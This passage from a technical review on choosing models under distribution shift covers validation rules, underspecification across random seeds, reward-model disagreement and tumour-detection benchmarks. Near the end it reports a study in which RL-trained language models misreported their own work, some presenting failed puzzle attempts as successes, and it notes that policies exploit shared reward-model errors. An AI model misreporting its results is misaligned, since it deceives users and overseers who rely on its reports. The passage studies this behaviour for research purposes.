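After the test, Zaveri compared nine variants of the rule with training-domain validation on all 22 targets from the four datasets. Two of the variants in effect break ties, by picking the setting with the highest R among those of the 16 shortlisted settings whose training-domain score is within a fixed tolerance of the best. With a tolerance of 0.5 points, this averaged 0.465 points below training-domain validation (interval −1.051 to +0.118) and did better on six targets, worse on eleven and the same on five. With a tolerance of 1.0 point, it averaged 0.041 points below and did better on seven targets and worse on fourteen.

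All nine variants did worse on more targets than they did better, and the highest average was +0.086. This comparison is exploratory because the target results were already known. But comparing several rules after the fact usually makes the best one look better than it is, so the lack of a clear winner counts against the idea.

One variant also shows why a rule needs a fresh test. The frozen rule won on five targets and lost on three when its chosen setting ranked second to eighth by training-domain validation, and it lost on all six targets when its choice ranked ninth to sixteenth. A variant that shortened the list to eight, the obvious repair, still averaged −0.371.

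A validation score can rank a whole pool of settings well but still rank the best ones poorly. On the development targets, the average rank correlation with target accuracy was 0.874 for training-domain validation and 0.824 for the plain leave-one-domain-out mean. Yet the setting selected using the leave-one-domain-out mean was 2.063 points below the best, more than twice the shortfall with training-domain validation. A high correlation can come mostly from ranking bad settings below good ones, which doesn't help in choosing among the good ones.

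Missing the best setting may also reduce performance only slightly. In *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026), which tests models that outline structures in medical images, in-distribution validation failed to pick the best setting for at least one outside test set in five of six searches. In one of those five, the chosen learning rate was still the best on average across three outside polyp datasets. When in-distribution validation chooses this well, a new selection rule can improve little on it.

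### The argument from model complexity

Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, argue that holding out domains is the better way to choose. They start from a bound on a model's expected error on new domains. If there are n training domains with m examples each, and the loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ

new-domain error ≤ training error + 2R(mn) + 2R(n) + 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2mn) + 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

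Here R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. It typically shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size. Both the bound and leave-one-domain-out validation assume that all the domains come from one population.

R(mn) limits how far a model can overfit the training examples, and R(n) limits how far it can overfit the training domains. Because n is much smaller than mn, the second term is usually larger, so the best model for new domains should be simpler than the best model for familiar ones. Training-domain validation tends to choose a model that is too complex, because its examples come from the training domains and so cannot reveal overfitting to them. Holding out a domain exposes this overfitting, and Li and colleagues add that the error on held-out domains is an unbiased estimate of the expected error on a new one, whereas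 the error on familiar domains is too optimistic.

The bound supports this argument qualitatively but is too loose to be useful for a typical benchmark. With three training domains and δ = 0.05, its last term alone is 2.35, although the loss cannot exceed 1. That term drops below 1 only with 17 or more domains. An unbiased score also has limited value for selection, which depends only on the order of the candidates, because a score from three domains may be too noisy to get that order right.

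The experiments are more persuasive. Li and colleagues trained linear support vector machines, which separate classes with a flat boundary, mostly on features from a frozen pretrained network. They varied C, a number that controls how complex the classifier can become, by a factor of about a million. The table gives the average target accuracy in per cent for each rule for choosing C. Rotated MNIST used raw pixels, and the other rows used features from the larger of two pretrained networks.

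| Dataset | Held-out domains | Training-domain validation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 71.6 | 71.2 | +0.4 |
| PACS | 74.3 | 70.6 | +3.7 |
| VLCS | 80.4 | 80.5 | −0.1 |
| OfficeHome | 73.6 | 73.1 | +0.5 |
| SVIRO | 97.2 | 95.3 | +1.9 |
| Terra Incognita | 45.4 | 38.8 | +6.6 |

The smaller network showed a similar pattern, with gains of 4.0 points on Terra Incognita and 3.2 on SVIRO. In all 11 comparisons, holding out domains led to a simpler classifier, as predicted.

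Zaveri found no reliable gain on the same two datasets, SVIRO and Terra Incognita, but the candidates were very different. Li and colleagues' candidates differed only in complexity, and the training problem has a single best solution for each value of C, so the starting weights do not matter. Zaveri's differed in six settings, several of which affect complexity only indirectly, and training for 200 updates leaves less opportunity to overfit. The shortlist kept only settings that did well on familiar domains, so it may also have removed the simpler models that are preferable according to the argument. These differences make the two results compatible. Holding out domains seems most useful when the candidates differ mainly in complexity and training-domain validation selects models that are too complex.

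Li and colleagues call their result decisive and attribute DomainBed's opposite finding to noise, arguing that 20 settings and three repetitions are too few to tune a deep network reliably. This is plausible, but they did not repeat DomainBed's comparison of selection rules with a denser search. The May 2024 revision of their paper, retitled *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues, 2022), omits the comparison of selection rules from the main text but keeps the advice to regularise heavily when little is known about how the domains differ.

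### Holding out a combination of attributes

In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of shift, in which models had to recognise new combinations of familiar attributes, such as a green apple after training on yellow apples and green bananas. They compared ways of choosing a checkpoint within each run, including validation on held-out images of the training combinations and validation on images of a single combination kept out of training.

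Checkpoints chosen with in-distribution validation fell an average of 9.26 points below the best test accuracy their run reached at any time, compared with 9.97 points for those chosen with the held-out combination. A weighted mix of the two scores also did worse than in-distribution validation alone.

The 0.71-point difference is small compared with the shortfall that remained under either rule, part of which arises because the benchmark takes the best of many noisy test scores. Camposampiero and colleagues also used only one combination, a very small sample of the possible shifts, rather than rotating through several. Their result therefore counts against a single narrow validation shift more than against leave-one-domain-out validation as a whole.

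### Which explanations have evidence behind them

The results may be weak because there are too few domains to average over. If the candidates rank differently from one domain to the next, an average over three domains depends heavily on which three they are. A standard deviation from three numbers is even less stable. The revised theory by Gouk and colleagues implies that the number of domains matters less when the domains are similar. Comparing SVIRO, which has nine training domains for each target, with Terra Incognita, which has three, provides a rough check. The frozen rule did worse on SVIRO, so more domains were not enough to make it work, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to show whether having too few domains explains the weak results.

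Leave-one-domain-out validation also scores models trained on fewer domains than the final one. With four domains, each scored model learns from two and the final model from three. The complexity argument implies that the scored models need stronger regularisation, so the rule could choose settings that regularise the final model too strongly. On SVIRO, the scored models learn from only one fewer domain (eight rather than nine), and the rule still did not help. Zaveri notes that the experiments cannot separate this effect from the value of testing on an unseen domain. One could separate them by training each model on the reduced set of domains and scoring it both on those domains and on the one left out.

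*On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) makes a related comparison on tabular data, changing only the validation data while keeping the training data and tuning budget fixed. Selecting on shifted data generally gave better results on shifted test data. When the training set was already large, selecting on in-distribution data could even make shifted performance worse as the set grew further. This shows that the choice of validation data can matter by itself. But the study used a fixed shifted validation set, like an extra hospital reserved for selection, so it does not test rotating through the training domains.

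The shifts among the training domains may be unlike the shift to the target, as they are in Colored MNIST with its reversed domain. On natural data the evidence is indirect. The plain leave-one-domain-out mean tracked target accuracy better than training-domain validation on OfficeHome (a rank correlation of 0.980 against 0.941) but worse on VLCS (0.668 against 0.806), as one would expect if the training domains resembled the target more in OfficeHome than in VLCS.

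A wider range of validation shifts might help. *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization* (Efthymiadis, Tolias and Chum, 2024) used only one training domain and made a shifted validation set by altering its images in 76 ways. Compared with ordinary validation, this raised target accuracy by 15.4% in relative terms when choosing among methods, but by only 1.6% when tuning the learning rate. The approach also avoids the previous problem because it doesn't remove a domain from training, so the gain can't be attributed to the wider range alone.

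Noise in the scores is another possible cause, since picking the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky candidates. One of Zaveri's nine variants penalised settings whose R varied between seeds, and averaged −0.169 points. This is weak evidence against seed noise as the main cause, because two or three seeds give only a crude measure of variation.

Compute is the one factor that the experiments rule out as an explanation. In the first study, both rules covered the same number of settings, so the leave-one-domain-out rule required training three times as many models, and it still showed no advantage. In the second, training-domain validation took 2,688 training runs across the 14 test targets, and the reranking step added another 4,896. None of these studies compared the rules at equal total compute, which would have let training-domain validation choose from a much larger pool of candidates.

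## Identically trained models that differ under stress tests

The candidates in DomainBed's searches and in Zaveri's pools differed in their settings, so a gap between two of them on the target could come from a better learning rate or from chance. To isolate ties, a researcher can fix every setting, change only the random seed, and compare the resulting models on something that ordinary validation doesn't cover. D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, ran such experiments on image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records, and a related one on genetics. In each area, they found that models with nearly the same held-out score differed in ways that matter in use.

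### Underspecification and structural conflict

In the 2022 journal version of their paper, D'Amour and colleagues apply the term "underspecified" to the whole pipeline, including both training and validation. A developer can therefore make a pipeline less underspecified by adding a validation check, without changing the training.

A small example shows how exact ties can arise. Suppose that two input features, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the training domain, and that the model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. All weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 then give identical predictions, and no amount of held-out data from that domain can separate them. Suppose also that in a new domain x₂ = x₁ + d, where d is a random error with mean zero and variance v, unrelated to x₁ or the label. The model's mean squared error rises by

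w₂² × v,

which is zero if the model ignores x₂, v/4 if it weights the features equally, and v if it relies on x₂ alone. Nothing in the training data favours one of these models, so incidental details such as the starting weights decide which one the developer gets.

Structural conflict differs from underspecification in that the model with the best in-distribution accuracy must use a spurious feature. In Colored MNIST, for example, a classifier that ignores colour scores 10 points lower on the training domains. Validation on those domains therefore favours the wrong model, and the developer has to accept a lower in-distribution score to get a better model. With underspecification, the better model scores just as well in-distribution. It may already be among the tied runs, but the developer has no reason to pick it. If even one tied run behaves well on the new data, structural conflict cannot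 be what made the other runs fail.

### Stratified, shifted and contrastive tests

A stress test probes one required behaviour that in-distribution accuracy does not check. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three kinds:

- A stratified test divides a test set by some attribute, such as patients' skin type, and compares the model's scores across the groups.
- A shifted test scores the model on data from another distribution, such as photographs from a new type of camera.
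- A contrastive test changes one thing in an individual input, such as the gender of a person in a sentence, and checks whether the output changes in an unwanted way.

These tests need different data. A stratified test can reuse existing labels, but small groups give noisy scores. A shifted test usually needs labelled examples from somewhere else. A contrastive test can work without labels, because the developer only needs to know whether a change to the input should affect the output.

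### Fifty image classifiers

For their main vision experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The networks averaged 75.9% accuracy on the standard validation photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. The team then tested them on ImageNet-C, which applies defects such as pixelation, motion blur and altered contrast to those photographs. On pixelated images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, about 22 times as large.

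Sampling noise cannot explain this, because the standard error of an accuracy measured on the 50,000 validation photographs is at most 0.22 points. If the accuracies are roughly normally distributed, the best of 50 networks will be about 2.25 standard deviations above the average, or 5.4 points on pixelated images. That is three times CORAL's largest average lead over ERM in DomainBed.

In their summary for a general audience, *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) describe the variation on some corruptions as "orders of magnitude" greater than on standard validation. For pixelation, this is true of the variance, which is nearly 500 times as large, but the standard deviation is only a little over one order of magnitude larger.

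The team also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images. All 30 started from the same weights, but varying the fine-tuning seed still produced a similar pattern, so extensive shared pretraining did not remove the effect.

### Eyes, skin and kidneys

Medical images provide similar evidence, but it is weaker because the test sets are much smaller. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the seed. They tested the models on 287 images from a camera type that had supplied no training data. Differences between models on so few images can arise by chance, so the team tested whether the spread in AUROC (the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) was wider than standard validation would predict, and found that it was (p = 0.007).

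They also trained ten models to recognise skin conditions and compared their accuracy by skin type. The spread between seeds was wider than expected for type IV (p = 0.03), but noise could explain it for the other types. One such result among several groups is weak evidence, because with four groups, for example, chance alone would produce at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower about 11% of the time. Trained laypeople had estimated the skin types from photographs, so some skin-type labels may be wrong. In their summary, D'Amour and Heller treat the skin and retina results as similar, which is a stronger claim than these p-values support.

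The health-records study examined models that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Records contain physiological signals, such as the level of a substance in the blood, and operational ones, such as when staff ordered a test and which other tests they ordered with it. Operational signals can help prediction because staff order extra tests, or order them at unusual hours, when they are worried about a patient. But a model that relies on these habits may fail in a hospital with a different routine.

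To measure this reliance, D'Amour and colleagues altered the records of the same patients by shifting the recorded times and removing laboratory results outside a basic blood panel. They then counted how often a model changed its decision about whether a patient was at risk. This number varied with the seed, so models from the same procedure relied on operational signals to different degrees. The test does not show which model would predict best at another hospital, because some of the removed results may carry real medical information, and a model that used them would change its decisions for good reason.

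### A direct measure of how well the ranking carries over

The genetics case is closest to the example with two equal features. A polygenic risk score adds up the effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait, here eye pressure. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so several variants in a region of the genome can predict the trait about equally well in one population. In another population, those variants may not occur together in the same way, so the score's accuracy can depend on which ones it uses.

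D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores that differed in which variant represented each region, and tested them on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, and on participants from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between performance in the two populations was 0.135. This is close to r in the earlier worked example, which determines how much a selection rule gains. The best of 1,000 normal draws lies about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so a researcher who picked the top score among British participants would expect to gain only about 0.44 standard deviations (0.135 × 3.24) in the other population.

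Choosing a network by a stress test may not solve the problem. Among the image classifiers, correlations between accuracies on different corruptions were also weak, so the best network on pixelated images may not be the best on blurred ones. If the correlation between two corruptions were 0.2 (an invented figure), picking the best of 50 networks on the first would raise expected accuracy on the second by 0.2 × 2.25 = 0.45 standard deviations. The developer would need to know which defect the target images will have, or test for several and decide how much each matters.

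The study also measured the spread in performance and did not test selection. In an appendix, D'Amour and colleagues pick the best of the 50 networks on a stress test, but they evaluate it on the same stress-test data. With so many images, the winner's lead on pixelated photographs is probably real. It is unknown whether that lead would carry over to images from a new camera, and the weak correlations between performance on different corruptions give reason to doubt it. The proposals for clinical stress testing that build on this work have the same problem.

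### One hundred versions of BERT

Researchers can examine what tied runs of a language model have learned by writing sentences that separate one strategy from another. D'Amour and colleagues studied reliance on gender in 100 fine-tuned versions of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Fine-tuning adapts a model to a task by training it further on labelled examples. For one measure, they paired a sentence about an occupation with a sentence about a man and then with one about a woman, and compared the model's similarity scores for the two pairs. The models relied on the link between gender and occupation to different degrees depending on the seed, even though the training procedure was the same.

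McCoy, Min and Linzen found even larger differences in an earlier experiment, reported in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for which the model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All the runs began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

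On held-out MNLI pairs, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. If the scores are normally distributed, that range implies a standard deviation of about 0.24 points, which is smaller than the standard error of any single score on the 9,815 examples (0.37 points). On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples, and on 72% of the examples the 100 runs were either all right or all wrong.

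McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose three shortcuts. One is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This often gives the right answer on MNLI, but "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". The table shows percentage accuracy on the five constructions where this word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer.

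| Construction | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| Prepositional phrase | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| Relative clause | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 |
| Conjunction | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 |
| Passive | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

On the half of the test where "implies" is always the wrong answer, the runs' accuracy, averaged over the five constructions, ranged from 5% to 55%. On the matching pairs for which "implies" is right, every run scored at least 93%. Over both halves, the best run therefore averaged at least 74%, while the worst averaged at most 52%, about the same as guessing or always answering "implies".

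Choosing among runs can correct a failure only if some of the runs avoid it. All 100 runs failed on the passive sentences, so no choice among them would have helped. The same is largely true of another shortcut, which assumes that a sentence implies any unbroken stretch of its own words. Accuracy ranged only from 1% to 14% on cases where that shortcut fails. To correct these failures, the developer would need different training data or a different kind of model.

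Selection looks more promising for the other four constructions. McCoy and colleagues report a standard deviation of 12 points for the average over all five. Based on the figures in the table, it would be about 6 points if the runs' accuracies on the constructions were uncorrelated and 13 points if they were perfectly correlated. The reported value implies an average correlation of about 0.8, so a run that does well on swapped subjects and objects tends to do well on prepositional phrases too.

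This contrasts with the image corruptions and suggests that a stress test can guide selection when the same shortcut causes errors in different tests. The constructions here look different but share such a shortcut, so a test on one gives information about the others. If the correlation of 0.8 holds for this pair, a developer who picked the best of ten runs on swapped sentences could expect to gain roughly 0.8 × 1.54 × 18, or 22 points, on sentences with prepositional phrases. This estimate is rough because the accuracies are not normally distributed. The study also didn't select a run this way and check it on new data.

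Later work on the same 100 models supports the idea of a common cause. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes one group of runs that used syntax and another that treated a sentence much like an unordered bag of words. It also cites a finding that the groups lie in separate low-error regions of the loss surface, called basins, with higher error between them. A developer might therefore be able to sort the runs into groups from their weights alone, but would still need a test to learn which group to use.

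### When the model causes the shift

In the cases so far, the new data existed before the developer chose a model. A reward model changes the data it has to judge. It is a network that scores a language model's responses, and developers use it in place of human raters to steer the language model towards responses that people prefer. It usually learns from pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂, the standard model sets

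P(y₂ preferred to y₁) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)),

where r is the reward and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between two rewards counts, so adding a constant to every reward for one prompt leaves the fit unchanged. This is an exact case of underspecification but mostly a harmless one, because the constant does not alter the order of responses to that prompt.

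In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) removed this ambiguity with a small penalty and looked for differences that do matter. They pretrained a T5 language model from scratch with five seeds at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each model with five more seeds. This gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a dialogue, and writing summaries that stay true to their source.

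The reward models had similar in-distribution accuracy. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% on the Reddit task (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on dialogue (standard deviation 0.6 points). Eisenstein and colleagues then used them for best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n responses and the reward model picks one. The table shows the percentage of the time that two reward models picked the same response out of 16. They would agree 6% of the time by chance.

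| Parameters | Reddit, same pretraining seed | Reddit, different | Dialogue, same pretraining seed | Dialogue, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 69.5 | 44.7 | 62.0 | 40.6 |
| 770 million | 65.1 | 39.4 | 57.9 | 41.3 |
| 3 billion | 56.7 | 40.0 | 54.7 | 43.6 |

Two reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time at every size. This is consistent with McCoy and colleagues' conjecture that repeating BERT's pretraining would increase the variation between runs. Agreement did not consistently increase with model size. It rose slightly on dialogue but not on the Reddit task for reward models with different pretraining seeds, and fell on both tasks for those that shared a pretraining seed.

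The rewards suggest that disagreement about the top choice matters. It would matter less if several of the 16 responses were about equally good. On the Reddit task, the largest reward models gave an average reward of 0.673 to a single response and 2.881 to the response they scored highest out of 64. Reward models from other pretraining seeds gave that same response 2.349, so the gain was only about 76% as large by their scores. It was 89% as large when scored by reward models with the same pretraining seed, which suggests that they share some of the first model's errors and so provide a less independent check.

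The disagreement grew when Eisenstein and colleagues trained the language model to maximise the reward instead of only choosing among its responses. As training on the Reddit task proceeded, the rank correlation between different reward models' scores fell, and it fell furthest when the penalty for departing from the original language model was weak. The language model moves towards whatever its reward model scores too highly, so each reward model leads to a different shift. A validation set collected in advance cannot fully represent these shifts, which makes choosing a reward model harder than choosing a classifier for a known new camera.

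Reward models can agree and still be wrong. When a language model was trained for helpfulness with three of the five reward models in one group, about half of its answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Training on the average score of all five gave the same result. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason: averaging reward models removes their independent errors but keeps the errors they share. A developer who looked only for disagreement between runs would miss this failure.

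These experiments show that tied reward models differ, but not which one a developer should choose. Eisenstein and colleagues judged the final responses with a larger reward model and a separate language model, without new human ratings. They report average results for single reward models, so their results don't show how much better the best of the 25 would have been.

### Newer language models and reward models

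Seed comparisons are still uncommon for large language models because each fine-tuning run is expensive, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out. Existing studies mostly support the earlier findings, but fine-tuned runs do not always perform equally well in-distribution, and some model families vary much less than others.

The first qualification matters most for small datasets. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared five seeds on two collections of language tasks and found that the standard deviation of accuracy reached 4.3 points on one task (a variance of 18.22). When runs differ this much, ordinary validation may identify a better one. No seed was best across tasks, not even 42, which some practitioners believe to be lucky, so a developer can't rely on a seed that won on one task to win on another.

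Jordan shows how to tell real in-distribution differences from noise. He fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise whether two sentences mean the same thing. For the smaller model, test-set accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points across runs, but he estimated it would be only 0.21 on an unlimited supply of similar examples. The top 15% of seeds on the validation set beat the average by just 0.09 points on the test set. If validation accuracy had predicted test accuracy perfectly, the lead would have been about 1.2 points, so the correlation between the two was only about 0.07. For the larger model, the estimated standard deviation on unlimited data was 2.08 points, so its runs really did differ in-distribution.

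*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that reward models disagree even when most of the network is identical. The team trained ten reward models on the same data. To save computation, they froze the underlying language model, Gemma-2B, and trained only the final part that outputs the score. For the same response, the variance between the ten scores ranged from 3 to 14, and a constant offset between models did not explain it. This is weaker evidence than the choices Eisenstein and colleagues measured, because a model that uses a wider scale than another can give very different scores and still rank every response in the same order.

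The most detailed recent evidence is on whether models admit failure. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained language models on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining four numbers to reach a target. The models first learned from examples to report failed attempts. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them only for solving the puzzle, so reporting a failure earned nothing. The table gives the range across repeated training runs.

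| Model | Runs | Puzzles solved | Failures admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 20 | 34–49% | 26–90% |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 20 | 38–49% | 7–90% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 8 | 30–62% | 6–63% |

Most of these runs would not count as tied under a one-point tolerance, because their solve rates are too far apart. But the rate of admitting failure varied even more, with a standard deviation 3.9 times that of the solve rate for the smaller Qwen model and 7.5 times for OLMo. Among 19 runs of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the share of failures that the model presented as successes ranged from 2% to 59%.

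The 32-billion-parameter model learned to report failures from an instruction in its prompt rather than from training examples, so the variation can occur without teaching the behaviour beforehand. The table's figures for this model come from a conservative automatic detector, and a calibration based on human reading gave a range of 17% to 100%. The model's solve rate also varied widely, so it is a poorer example of models that match on one measure and differ on another. Smaller experiments with the Gemma and Phi families did not show as large a spread, so developers have to measure the variation for their own model.

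These tests used the same kind of puzzle as training, not a new domain. The behaviour varied across runs because the reward did not cover it. Feng and colleagues checked this explanation with the harmless phrase "Thanks for the question." When the training examples gave no rule for when to use the phrase, its frequency after reinforcement learning ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether the phrase should appear, all 20 runs followed the rule halfway through reinforcement learning, and 19 still did at the end.

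Very small differences changed the outcome. In one experiment, the team kept the seed and the order of the data fixed and changed only how the software divided each batch of examples for processing. The division should make no difference in exact arithmetic, but it affects rounding. Across six ways of dividing the batch, the share of failures the models admitted ranged from 19% to 85%, while the solve rate stayed between 33% and 46%. When the team repeated one configuration exactly, the results were identical all five times.

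Choosing a good checkpoint partway through training may not help if training continues. Feng and colleagues restored one model at step 150 and continued training it ten times with different random sampling. By step 300, the share of failures that each continuation admitted ranged from 11% to 88%. This was the widest spread in eight such tests, and the median standard deviation across them was 10 points. A developer who selects a checkpoint for this behaviour should test it again after any further training.

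Feng and colleagues also tried to reduce the variation during training by penalising the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on problems it failed to solve. For the smallest Qwen model, this cut the standard deviation in admitted failures from 18.9 to 8.9 points, but the model also solved fewer puzzles. Part of the reduction came from slower learning. When the team compared runs at the same average solve rate, the penalty still cut the standard deviation by 36%, from 13.9 to 8.9 points.

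## Tumour detection across hospitals: a benchmark with its own shifted validation set

D'Amour and colleagues showed that the random seed affects how well a model performs on shifted data, but they did not choose a run on one shifted dataset and then test it on another. The *WILDS* benchmark makes this possible for tumour detection. Its version of Camelyon17, a collection of microscope slides, reserves one hospital's slides for choosing a model and another's for testing it.

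### Five hospitals

The slides show sections of lymph nodes from patients whose breast cancer may have spread. Five hospitals in the Netherlands supplied ten slides each, and pathologists marked the tumours. *WILDS* cuts the slides into about 456,000 overlapping patches, each 96 pixels square. The model decides whether the central 32 by 32 pixels of a patch contain any tumour tissue. Half of the patches have tumour tissue there, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

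| Part of the dataset | Source | Slides | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Three hospitals | 30 | 302,436 |
| In-distribution validation | The same three hospitals | The same 30 | 33,560 |
| Shifted validation | A fourth hospital | 10 | 34,904 |
| Test | A fifth hospital | 10 | 85,054 |

The hospitals differ mainly in how they stain the tissue, which changes its colour. The team chose the hospital with the most visually distinctive patches for the test, so the shift to the test hospital is probably larger than the shift to the validation hospital. This makes selection harder than if the team had assigned the two roles at random.

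In-distribution validation is unusually easy here because the validation patches come from the same slides as the training patches. Neighbouring patches start 32 pixels apart, so a validation patch can share two-thirds of its pixels with a training patch. A model with a high score may therefore fail even on new slides from the training hospitals.

### Selecting at the fourth hospital

*WILDS* selects models on shifted validation data by default because the aim is high accuracy on unfamiliar domains. For Camelyon17, the team trained DenseNet-121, a standard image-classification network, from scratch for five epochs (passes through the training data) with each of nine combinations of learning rate and weight penalty. For each combination, they kept the epoch with the highest accuracy at the validation hospital, then chose the combination whose best epoch scored highest.

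They also repeated the selection with in-distribution validation data. The table gives ERM's mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across seeds in brackets.

| Data used for selection | In-distribution accuracy | Test-hospital accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 98.7 (0.1) | 65.8 (4.9) |
| Validation hospital | 93.2 (5.2) | 70.3 (6.4) |

Selecting on data from the validation hospital raised test accuracy by 4.5 points and lowered in-distribution accuracy by 5.5. With ten independent runs under each rule, the test gain has a standard error of roughly 2.5 points, so it is suggestive but could be due to chance. On the five other datasets where the team made this comparison, selecting on shifted data raised test accuracy by 0 to 1.2 points.

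DomainBed found the opposite when it held out training domains. *WILDS* suggests that its datasets may behave differently because they tend to have many more domains, but Camelyon17 has only three training hospitals. A more likely reason is that validation at the fourth hospital scores the same checkpoints the developer will choose from, while leave-one-domain-out validation does not.

The runs selected on in-distribution data are clearly tied in-distribution, but their accuracy varies about 49 times as much at the test hospital. Yet the *WILDS* paper reports that the standard deviation, averaged over most of its datasets, is similar on shifted data (2.6%) and in-distribution data (2.0%), and it questions how often underspecification is a problem. That average includes an in-distribution standard deviation of 5.2 points for Camelyon17, which comes from stopping each run at its best epoch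 for the validation hospital. With in-distribution selection it is 0.1 points, so the similarity partly reflects the selection rule.

When the team moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training data, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so the hospital's patches are not simply harder to classify. Adding that one labelled slide helped more than using a whole other hospital for selection.

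### From one hospital to the next

A validation hospital can help to choose an epoch but still be a poor guide to which seed is best. *WILDS* plots each seed's accuracy at the validation hospital against its accuracy at the test hospital, and concludes that some models do well everywhere but that "we cannot reliably choose these models from just the training/validation set".

With a standard deviation of 6.4 points, the best of ten seeds should score about 9.9 points above the average at the test hospital. By the earlier formula, a developer who picks the seed with the best validation score can expect to gain 4.9 points if the correlation between scores at the two hospitals is 0.5, but only 1.0 point if it is 0.1.

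Labelling more patches from the same slides would hardly improve the choice. If the 34,904 patches were independent, the standard error of a validation score would be only about 0.2 points. But they come from just ten slides, so the error in estimating accuracy across the whole hospital is larger. Adding more slides would reduce it.

Early stopping also makes the validation scores less informative for choosing among runs. Each run stops at its best epoch for the validation hospital, which inflates its score there and probably narrows the differences between runs. ERM's scores had a standard deviation of 3.1 points at that hospital, about half the standard deviation at the test hospital.

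Accuracy on the validation hospital also poorly predicted which training method is best. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent over ten seeds, with standard deviations.

| Method | In-distribution | Validation hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.2 (5.2) | 84.9 (3.1) | 70.3 (6.4) |
| GroupDRO | 93.7 (5.2) | 85.5 (2.2) | 68.4 (7.3) |
| IRM | 91.6 (7.7) | 86.2 (1.4) | 64.2 (8.1) |
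| CORAL | 95.4 (3.6) | 86.2 (1.4) | 59.5 (7.7) |

ERM scored lowest at the validation hospital but highest at the test hospital. CORAL led ERM by 1.3 points at the validation hospital, only about 1.2 times the standard error of the difference, so a developer had no firm reason to prefer it. Choosing CORAL for that lead would have lost 10.8 points relative to ERM at the test hospital, more than three times the standard error, and the validation results did not indicate that CORAL would do so badly there.

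A recent replication also shows how much a model's results can differ between two unfamiliar hospitals. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes a DenseNet-121 trained for ten epochs with the *WILDS* settings, with the checkpoint chosen on in-distribution data. The model scored 96.6% on in-distribution validation but 78.7% and 67.3% at the two held-out hospitals. The *WILDS* team warns that testing at a single outside hospital may not be enough, and notes that differences between hospitals also reduce the accuracy of chest X-ray models.

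Because of this variation, the team asks researchers to submit ten seeds for Camelyon17 instead of the usual three. Averaging over ten seeds makes the comparison between methods fairer, but a hospital that installs a single model gets the performance of one training run rather than the average.

### When higher in-distribution accuracy means lower accuracy elsewhere

The *WILDS* results suggest that a model may have to give up some in-distribution accuracy to do well at a new hospital. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) examined this possibility on Camelyon17 using far more models.

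They started from ten DenseNet-121 networks that the *WILDS* team had trained with different seeds. They froze all but the last layer of each network, a linear classifier that turns the network's features into a decision, and retrained that layer from random weights with ten new seeds for one to ten epochs. This gave 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 models trained by ERM.

To cover a wider range of behaviour, they repeated the retraining with a method that trains 24 classifiers at once and pushes them apart. It minimizes

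classification loss + λ × Σ ∇gᵢ(h) · ∇gⱼ(h),

where the sum runs over all training images and all pairs of classifiers. Here h stands for the image's features, and the gradient ∇gᵢ(h) measures how much classifier i's highest class score changes with each feature. The product is large when two classifiers respond to the same features in the same way, so the penalty encourages them to use different ones. This produced another 24,000 models.

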